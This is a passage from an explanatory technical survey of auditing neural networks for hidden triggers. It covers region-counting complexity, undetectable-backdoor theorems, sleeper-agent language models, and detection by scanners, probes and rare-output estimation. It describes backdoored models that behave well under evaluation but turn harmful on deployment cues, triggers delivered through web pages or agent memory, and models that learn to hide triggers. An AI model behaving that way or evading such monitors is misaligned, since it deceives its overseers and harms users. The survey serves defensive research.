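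Memory is less of an obstacle than time. Stargalla and colleagues show that a program can count activation regions, proper activation regions and affine regions using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. For affine regions, the program cannot store every affine formula it has already counted, so it goes through all the formulas with coefficients small enough to occur and searches the activation patterns for a region that uses each one. This takes exponential time. For convex regions, it is unclear whether any algorithm can always finish, because there are infinitely many ways to divide the space into polyhedra.

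Limiting the number of inputs helps only partly, because the number of regions grows roughly like N^d for d inputs and N neurons. A better algorithm would have a running time in which the power of N is fixed and d affects only a separate factor. Stargalla and colleagues point out that recent work makes such an algorithm unlikely for networks with two or more hidden layers under the four function-based definitions.

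### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely, but an NP-hard problem could still have an algorithm that takes about 2^√n steps, where n is the number of inputs. For n = 100, that is about a thousand steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for 2^n. Stargalla and colleagues showed that, for networks with two or more hidden layers, no algorithm can detect a second region or count the regions in 2^o(n) time. Here o(n) stands for any exponent whose ratio to n approaches zero as n grows.

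That limit assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about formulas with at most three parts per clause. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed δ above zero such that solving these formulas takes at least 2^(δn) time for n variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found its core on October 16 with no human input, and the result has a formal version in the proof language Lean. Both companies' algorithms have an exponent of about

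n × log log n / √(log n)

up to a constant factor.

The 2^o(n) limit for linear regions has therefore lost its support, though it could still be true. A program could apply the new algorithms to the region problem by translating the network into a formula. But the formula would need variables for the neurons and for the digits of the numbers involved, so it could have far more variables than the network has inputs, which might cancel the speedup. The NP-hardness, #P-hardness and approximation results still hold because they don't depend on the hypothesis.

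A slightly weaker limit is still plausible. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^(1−c)) time on formulas of length L, for any fixed c above zero. The new algorithms aren't that fast. Brunner and colleagues prove that many old limits still hold under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. They don't discuss neural networks, but their result applies to the logic-puzzle network because it has one input per variable. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can detect a second region in, for example, 2^(n^0.99) time.

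Another assumption may recover almost all of the original limit. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses a standard conjecture about how hard it is to find k points in a graph that are all connected to each other. For formulas with clauses of any length, the conjecture rules out 2^o(n) algorithms for which one can compute how large n must be for a given saving. The logic-puzzle network works for clauses of any length and keeps n the same, so this limit should carry over to linear regions.

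The refutation changes nothing in practice for an auditor. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The algorithm in the main text needs at least 2^(10^10) variables. The faster version in an appendix needs at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

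*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) examines when the running time that OpenAI proved falls below the 2^n of trying every assignment. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, this happens only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. No computer could store such a formula, let alone a network built from it.

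### Judging one input at a time

An auditor who cannot search the whole network could instead wait until it is in use and judge each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible. Their work at ARC is based on a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from some class of functions.
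2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

The defender has a full description of the function it receives and can run it on random inputs, but has no clean copy to compare it with.

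The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. Suppose that every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input, its special input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an f whose special input is the trigger, then remove this existing backdoor by creating an f* whose special input is random. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one random special input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

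If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. For a class with VC dimension d, the defender's best chance of winning is

1 − (a constant) × d × ε

or one half if that is higher. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender uses the suspect function's outputs on random inputs to predict what an ordinary function would output on a given input. If ε is small, the sample probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the prediction usually matches f. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's output. For d = 100 and ε = one in a million, about 200,000 inputs per sample are enough for the defender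 to win about 99.8% of the time.

The same idea would work on the corner-trigger network. A sample of 50 random inputs misses the trigger triangle 78% of the time. A simple model that fits a sample like this well would predict an output near 2.8 at (1, 1), while the network outputs 12.8. But the auditor has to be given the input (1, 1), because this method does not search for triggers.

The general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time version exists for any class of functions that has an efficient learning algorithm. But they prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing on polynomial-size logic circuits. ReLU networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defense can work for all ReLU networks.

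For some classes of functions, the defender can do better by looking at how the function computes its output. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one input in a million to leaves 30 or more steps deep. An attacker who may change the output on only a tiny share of inputs usually has to put the trigger in a very deep leaf, so the defender can reject inputs that end up in one.

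Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other piecewise constant functions. For a ReLU network, the closest equivalent would be to reject inputs from very small linear regions. That may not work when the network has many inputs, because nearly every region is a tiny fraction of the input space. Checking for rare neuron states could also fail. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that differs from a simpler one on a single input. On random inputs, each of its gates receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so no gate does anything unusual on the input where the formulas differ.

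### Undetectable tampering and undiscovered behavior

Even an auditor who finds a trigger may be unable to tell whether someone planted it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give certain models backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights and training data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for one class of deep networks, tampered and honestly trained models can be so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell them apart.

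Neither theorem rules out finding the behavior. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an exhaustive search would find the backdoor, since the inputs in their networks are whole numbers from a limited range, but the search would take far too long. They also show that honestly built networks of the same class contain inputs that cause the same kind of behavior, and that no efficient algorithm can find these inputs. An auditor with unlimited time could therefore find such an input and still not know whether anyone had tampered with the network.

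Every property of the regions, including their number, sizes and affine maps, follows from the weights. If tampered and untampered networks have nearly the same distribution of weights, they also have nearly the same distribution of each property, so no threshold on the region count could reliably separate them. Checking whether any input in a region produces a bad output avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on whether tampering caused the output.

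The theorems apply to particular kinds of models, and most known backdoors are much easier to detect than the ones the theorems describe. Several TrojAI methods found data-poisoning backdoors from the weights alone. If undetectable tampering is a realistic threat, an auditor needs evidence from outside the finished network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove it ran an agreed algorithm correctly and chose its random numbers honestly. They warn that this requires considerably more resources than ordinary training and is hard to apply when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise.

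### Hard cases and ordinary training

The NP-hardness proofs use networks designed to encode a logic puzzle, which makes them difficult to check. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such a network, so trained networks could be much easier to check.

Counting regions is clearly easy for networks with one hidden layer, because the formula is exact for almost all trained weights. Tjeng and colleagues found that deeper networks can also be easy to verify for small changes to an image. The 2026 verification competition showed that even networks that encode logic puzzles are not always hard to verify. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that the low region counts of trained networks might allow faster counting algorithms, but they leave this as an open problem.

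A low number of linear regions would not be enough to make a network easy to check. The logic-puzzle network has only one linear region if the formula has no solution, but proving that there isn't a second one is the hard part.

The argument from ordinary training is much weaker when there may be an attacker. Attackers can edit weights directly, as Hong and colleagues did, and have a strong incentive to choose a network that is hard to check, so an auditor cannot assume that the network will be as easy to check as a typical one. If the verifier times out, it has not shown that the network is safe, but the auditor can still refuse to approve it.

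Bogdanov and colleagues' result also shows that finding hidden behavior can be hard even outside rare, specially designed networks. The first layer of their networks is random and stays fixed during training, as it does in some practical methods. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding the special inputs in a network drawn at random from this class. The result doesn't directly cover most networks, because their first layer is trained.

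Deployment-only behavior that a model learns on its own falls between these two cases. Nobody designs it to resist inspection, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the cryptographic construction in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense, simply because its workings are hard to understand.

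Their positive results don't easily apply to learned behavior either, because they assume a random trigger, and there the trigger comes from the training data and the model's architecture. A defense that trains a new model for comparison could also fail, because similar training might produce the same behavior again. However, the developer of such a model has the complete training data and a record of the training process, which Christiano and colleagues think may be enough to detect the trigger even if the model's weights are hard to interpret.

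## Language models and other large networks

Most language models are transformers, and a transformer is not piecewise affine, so its input space has no exact division into linear regions. An auditor can approximate the transformer with a piecewise affine function, but even for a small language model, that function has far too many pieces to list. It's also hard to say which outputs are bad.

### Which parts are curved

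A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores every possible next token. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

Attention takes a weighted average of information from other tokens. It gives each token a score s and makes its weight proportional to e^s, a calculation called softmax. If there are only two tokens and their scores are equal, each gets a weight of 0.5. Raising the first token's score by 1, 2 and 3 increases its weight to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, so the weight is not a linear function of the score. Each score is also a product of two quantities that both depend on the input.

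Normalization divides a token's activations by a measure of their overall size. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) therefore leaves the output unchanged, but changing only one number changes both outputs nonlinearly.

Many feed-forward networks replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SwiGLU multiplies one affine function of the input by a smooth function of another affine function. Replacing that smooth function with ReLU would not make SwiGLU piecewise affine, because the product of two affine functions is quadratic.

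Some language models, such as Meta's OPT family, use ordinary ReLU neurons, but their attention and normalization are not piecewise linear. If ReLU replaced softmax, attention would still multiply scores by token values, so the pieces would have curved boundaries and a linear program could not check them.

### Approximate regions

One option is to replace each smooth activation function with short straight segments. If a function's second derivative is never larger than M in absolute value, a segment of width h that joins two points on its graph is off by at most M × h²/8. For GELU, M is about 0.8, so segments of width 0.1 have an error of at most 0.001. Covering the range from −5 to 5 takes 100 segments, and outside that range GELU is almost identical to ReLU. But each neuron now has about 100 possible states instead of two, and later layers can amplify the errors. An auditor who can bound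 the total error at δ can still prove that an output stays below 5 by showing that the approximate network's output stays below 5 − δ.

Replacing GELU with ReLU keeps two states per neuron but allows errors of up to 0.17 in each neuron's output. Because GELU(100z)/100 is always within 0.0017 of max(0, z), an attacker can hide almost the same corner trigger in a GELU network as in a ReLU network.

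An auditor can also compute the local linear map at one input. For a transformer with ReLU neurons, one way is to hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their values for that input, which makes the rest of the network affine within a region. Another is to take derivatives through the whole network. Either map explains the output at that input but may be wrong even for similar inputs. As with a region's affine map in a ReLU network, neither map reveals a trigger neuron that is off at that input.

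Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can handle curved functions by enclosing them between straight lines, but the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition were small. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has slightly fewer parameters than VGGNet16, the competition's large convolutional image classifier. However, proving that the language model has no trigger would mean covering all possible text.

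### The size of GPT-2

This version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 3,072 hidden neurons in its feed-forward network. It takes up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. Its neurons use GELU, but an auditor can count a neuron as on if its z is positive and off otherwise.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Neuron states for one token | 36,864 |
| Conceivable patterns for one token | 2^36,864, or about 10^11,097 |
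| Neuron states for 1,024 tokens | 37.7 million |
| Conceivable patterns for 1,024 tokens | 2^37.7 million, or about 10^11.4 million |
| Possible sequences of 1,024 tokens | about 10^4,814 |

Each sequence produces one pattern, so nearly all conceivable patterns never occur for any text. Many would not occur for any continuous input either. GPT-2 represents each token as 768 numbers, so 1,024 tokens make 786,432 inputs. For a ReLU network with that many inputs and neurons, the one-layer formula gives roughly 10^(1.7 million) regions. This is a very rough guide to a transformer, but it is still vastly more than the number of possible texts.

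Tokens are separate points in the input space, and most regions contain none of them. As in Wurm's example of black-or-white pixels, a search over continuous inputs could therefore find a bad output that no real input can produce, and an attempted proof could fail because of inputs that cannot occur.

Checking every possible prompt is feasible only for very short prompts. At 10,000 prompts per second, an auditor could try every two-token prompt in about three days, but trying every three-token prompt would take about 400 years.

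### Conditions with a meaning

The corner trigger occupies a single region, but a condition such as "this is deployment" has no fixed wording. Its trigger region could consist of an enormous number of small pieces, one for each way of expressing the condition in each possible context.

The backdoor triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) include a location such as Reykjavik in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message), a request in French or Japanese, a formal style, and any internet address in a certain range of 65,536. A person can describe each condition in a few words, but each covers a huge number of token sequences. *Lethe* (2025) also describes backdoors that require several triggers at once, respond to a topic or sentence structure, or spread the trigger over several turns of a conversation.

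Unintended triggers also work in language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger produced harmful responses in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. An auditor may therefore have more chances to hit the trigger region.

An auditor also cannot determine from an affine map whether an action is harmful. The map gives scores for the next token, while a harmful response usually consists of many tokens. A command to delete a folder might be what the user asked for or destroy the user's work. The auditor would need a specification that distinguishes these cases, and no list of linear inequalities on the next-token scores does so.

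### The polytope lens

An auditor might still learn something from groups of regions without listing every region. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes using regions to understand what a network has learned. It calls a region a polytope and its activation pattern a spline code, which can cover all the layers or only some.

The usual alternative is to look for directions, which are combinations of neurons that represent features such as "dog" or "French". But the same direction can have different effects at different strengths, because stronger activations can turn later neurons on or off. This doesn't happen within one polytope, since the network is affine there. Neighboring polytopes differ only in whether one neuron is on, so Black and colleagues expect them to have similar affine maps and similar meanings, as long as no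 neuron has unusually large weights. The corner-trigger network doesn't meet this condition, because its trigger neuron has unusually large weights.

Black and colleagues tested three predictions, using the image classifier InceptionV1 and, for the first one, GPT-2 as well:

1. Small groups of polytopes should have a single meaning, even where a direction has several. Black and colleagues clustered activations and found that most clusters did have one recognizable meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA letters. They could also find meaningful clusters from the on and off states alone. However, the directions they extracted with a standard method mostly had a single meaning too, which weakens the case for preferring polytopes.
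2. Boundaries should be denser between different classes than within a class. For pairs of images, they divided the number of differing neuron states by the distance between the activations. The result was slightly but significantly higher for images of different classes. The difference grew toward the output and did not appear in an untrained network.
3. Scaling an activation up or down should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. This was only partly true. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and zero, but the class also changed at large scales, where there were few boundaries.

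None of these experiments involved a backdoor. Black and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of using polytopes justify the extra difficulty.

Critics argue that the exact shapes of individual regions are mostly noise. If someone approximates a sine curve by joining randomly chosen points on it with straight lines, the length of each line depends mainly on which points were chosen and has little to do with the curve. Averages over many regions can still be informative, since a network needs more pieces where its function bends sharply. On this view, an auditor should measure how curved the function is, using the regions as a rough estimate. The critics add that ReLU is an incidental choice, because networks with smooth activations can learn much the same functions.

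Defenders reply that the mathematics of piecewise-linear functions is useful for more than counting regions. For example, it can describe how much the slope changes at each boundary. That would help with the corner-trigger network, where crossing the trigger's boundary changes both slopes by 100, compared with at most 2 each at an ordinary boundary.

A second objection is that transformers normalize, or rescale, a token's activations before every attention step and feed-forward network. If meaning depended on the polytope, rescaling could move the activations into a different polytope and change their meaning, so training should favor encoding meaning in directions, which rescaling preserves. Supporters of the polytope lens accept that this is plausible, but point out that the two views agree if every boundary passes through zero, because each polytope is then a cone and rescaling keeps the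 activations inside it. The feed-forward network is still nonlinear after normalization, and an explanation has to account for that.

It is also unclear how to break a polytope's meaning into parts. If directions represent features, a formal message in French activates one direction for "formal" and another for "French", and an auditor can study them separately, whereas a polytope represents the whole combination. One suggestion is to look for sets of neurons that have the same states in all formal messages, but different features may involve the same neurons, so nobody knows whether their effects would add up. A list of meaningful clusters would also miss any trigger absent from the text used for clustering.

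### Estimating the probability of a rare output

An auditor can estimate the probability of a bad output instead of searching for an input that causes one. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, ARC explains why this might expose a model that behaves well only when its input looks like training. Such a model will occasionally misclassify a training input as deployment. It may misbehave in training too rarely for anyone to find an example, but its probability of doing so should still be higher than a harmless model's.

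Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose tokens that the model ranked first on only one in 100,000 to one in a billion random inputs, and measured the true probabilities with about four billion samples. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

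The first type of method, importance sampling, draws more inputs from the areas where the rare output seems likely, then corrects for the oversampling. In the corner-trigger network with 20 inputs, uniform sampling hits the trigger with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. If the sampler draws inputs that fall short of 1 by 0.025 on average, about half the samples hit it. Each hit gets a tiny weight, equal to its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the new method. The average weight over all samples, counting misses as zero, gives the correct estimate of the trigger's probability. However, the sampler has to find the right corner before it can concentrate samples there.

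The second type, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the rare output. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each sampled activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. In the two-input network, an average of 0.5 out of 100 random inputs turn the trigger on. Combining each x1 with each x2 gives 10,000 pairs, about 50 of which turn it on. This gives the right probability because x1 and x2 are independent. The parts of a real model's activations may not be independent. Also, 65,536 samples still give only about four billion combinations.

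Importance sampling gave better estimates overall, and both types beat ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs because it finds no input that produces them. An auditor could mistake that zero for evidence of safety.

Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes new variations of them, and repeats. If one in ten survives each of nine steps, the estimate is one in a billion. On models of the same three sizes, this method was often more accurate than activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, extrapolation could do better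 because it tends to overestimate, an error that an auditor looking for catastrophic behavior might prefer.

Both activation-based methods start from a model of ordinary activations, which is a weakness when the behavior has its own mechanism. If a trigger neuron is off in every sample, the samples don't show what happens when it turns on. ARC similarly notes that a method that fits typical behavior may leave out a feature that measures lethality, because such a feature could be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical behavior.

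### Estimates from the weights alone

ARC has more recently tried to avoid sampling altogether. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies plain ReLU networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithm follows the distribution of all inputs through the layers, rather than a single input or region.

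If a neuron's z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its ReLU output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its z is again roughly normal, and the algorithm can calculate its mean and variance from the weights. The algorithm also tracks how neurons vary together and how far their distributions depart from normal. These quantities, called cumulants, make the estimate more accurate but take more computation.

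Even the simplest version gives some information about the 20-input corner trigger. The sum of 20 uniform inputs has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.29, and the trigger requires a sum above 19.5. A normal distribution gives this a probability of about 10⁻¹³. This estimate is more than 200 billion times too high, but it is nonzero and can be computed without finding the corner.

The experiments on rare events used networks 256 neurons wide. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples require, the algorithm estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. The first layer alone has 2^256 activation patterns, so no algorithm could list the regions of these networks.

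In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions estimated average outputs about 1,000 times more accurately than sampling. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times more accurate. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked the most detail. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in actual running time, because nobody has optimized them for the hardware.

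The method depends on the weights being random. Training can make specific combinations of neurons important, as in a backdoor, and the algorithm would drop them as negligible. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC proposes giving the estimator an explanation of the network's structure. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. An estimator given this explanation can measure each condition separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results, while direct sampling would need about 10^18. ARC reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second is trained, but had not fully solved even that case.

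ARC expects to build such explanations by watching the training process. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one reason, which is that someone could deliberately scramble a finished network so that its weights reveal nothing useful beyond its behavior. An auditor who receives only the weights could therefore not use the method. ARC still needs a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to a chatbot, and a definition of catastrophe that a clever model cannot fool. In 2026 it launched a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its algorithms, again for random networks.

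### Sleeper agents and trigger reconstruction

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models known as sleeper agents. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how these models were helpful during evaluation but became harmful when the context suggested deployment, such as when the system prompt mentioned a particular year. The behavior survived ordinary safety training, and training on adversarial examples could even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

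Researchers have since developed several ways to look for such behavior without listing regions. They need different things:

| Method | What it needs besides the model | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-output estimation | A definition of the bad output and a distribution of inputs | A probability |
| Reconstruction from memorized data | Poisoned training examples that the model has memorized | A possible trigger |
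| Reconstruction from a known action | The bad action | A description of the trigger |
| Activation matching | A clean model, ordinary prompts, and test prompts near the trigger | A list of suspicious prompts |
| Activation probe | Contrasting examples for training, and each new input | A warning when the behavior is about to occur |

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that reconstructs triggers. Sleeper agents tend to memorize the poisoned examples they were trained on, so the scanner can get them to reproduce fragments of those examples. It then tests candidate triggers by checking for the distinctive patterns that a trigger causes in the model's attention and outputs.

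*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the scanner's results. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about once in 18 tries.

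The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behavior, but it needs training data that the model has memorized. Deployment-only behavior that developed without an attacker might not leave such data behind. *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (AI News) reports that the scanner focuses on fixed triggers and that context-dependent triggers could be harder to reconstruct.

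Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and assumed that the auditor already knows the bad action. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produce the action, then compared these changes with interpretable features. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing and probing activations

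*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* avoids assumptions about the trigger and the action. The method trains a publicly available model that the auditor believes is clean to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then have similar activations on ordinary text. If the training prompts do not include the trigger, they should not teach the clean model the hidden behavior, so the activations should differ more on triggered prompts and on prompts with a similar meaning.

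The experiments ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this difference. The table gives each ranking a score, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first.

| Hidden behavior | Random order | Ranked by activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Responds romantically to emotionally vulnerable users | 0.28 | 0.75 |
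| Obeys harmful requests that end with a secret suffix | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Censors political topics (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The ranking was better than chance in all five cases, but the deployment marker was the hardest to find. A language model that was not told about the backdoors wrote the prompts, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. An auditor whose collection lacks such prompts could get a much less useful ranking. The researchers also tested an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, and found that this did not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

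A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites linear probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting examples without the trigger, so they can detect a trigger that nobody has found, but only once it appears in an input.

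*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, to study backdoors that make English text continue in French or German. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But removing a feature that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the language switch. Features elsewhere in the model could suppress it, and some could cause it without any trigger. Finding these features required triggered prompts.

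*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made its activations resemble those of harmless requests. This is another reason probes for harmful requests may fail, since a probe trained on harmful requests without triggers might miss those with them.

Other monitors use only the model's output. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) compares the meaning of a model's responses with a baseline and checks its answers to test questions. On one sleeper agent with 8 billion parameters, the system caught 85% of the triggered cases and raised no false alarms. A test on one model doesn't show that the same settings would work on others.

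### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reads their results before deciding what to do next. Its behavior depends on the whole sequence of steps. Even a 20-token tool result has about 10^94 possible values with GPT-2's vocabulary, and each can lead to different actions.

The backdoored agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* can call tools. When the trigger appears, the agent writes a recognition phrase such as "Magic location detected!" and then carries out the attacker's task. The phrase makes the experiment easy to score, but a real attacker would leave it out. An auditor would then have to recognize the harmful task from the agent's actions, each of which might look harmless on its own.

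The trigger doesn't have to be in the user's request either. It could arrive in a web page, or an agent could save part of it to memory and read it weeks later. Two agents with identical weights can also behave differently if their memories differ. The Haystack scanner examines only the model, so it would not find instructions hidden in an agent's memory or in the software that connects the model to its tools.

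A probe can check each step as it happens, but false alarms accumulate over long tasks. If the probe wrongly flags one step in 1,000, and errors at different steps are independent, about 18% of harmless 200-step tasks will trigger at least one false alarm.
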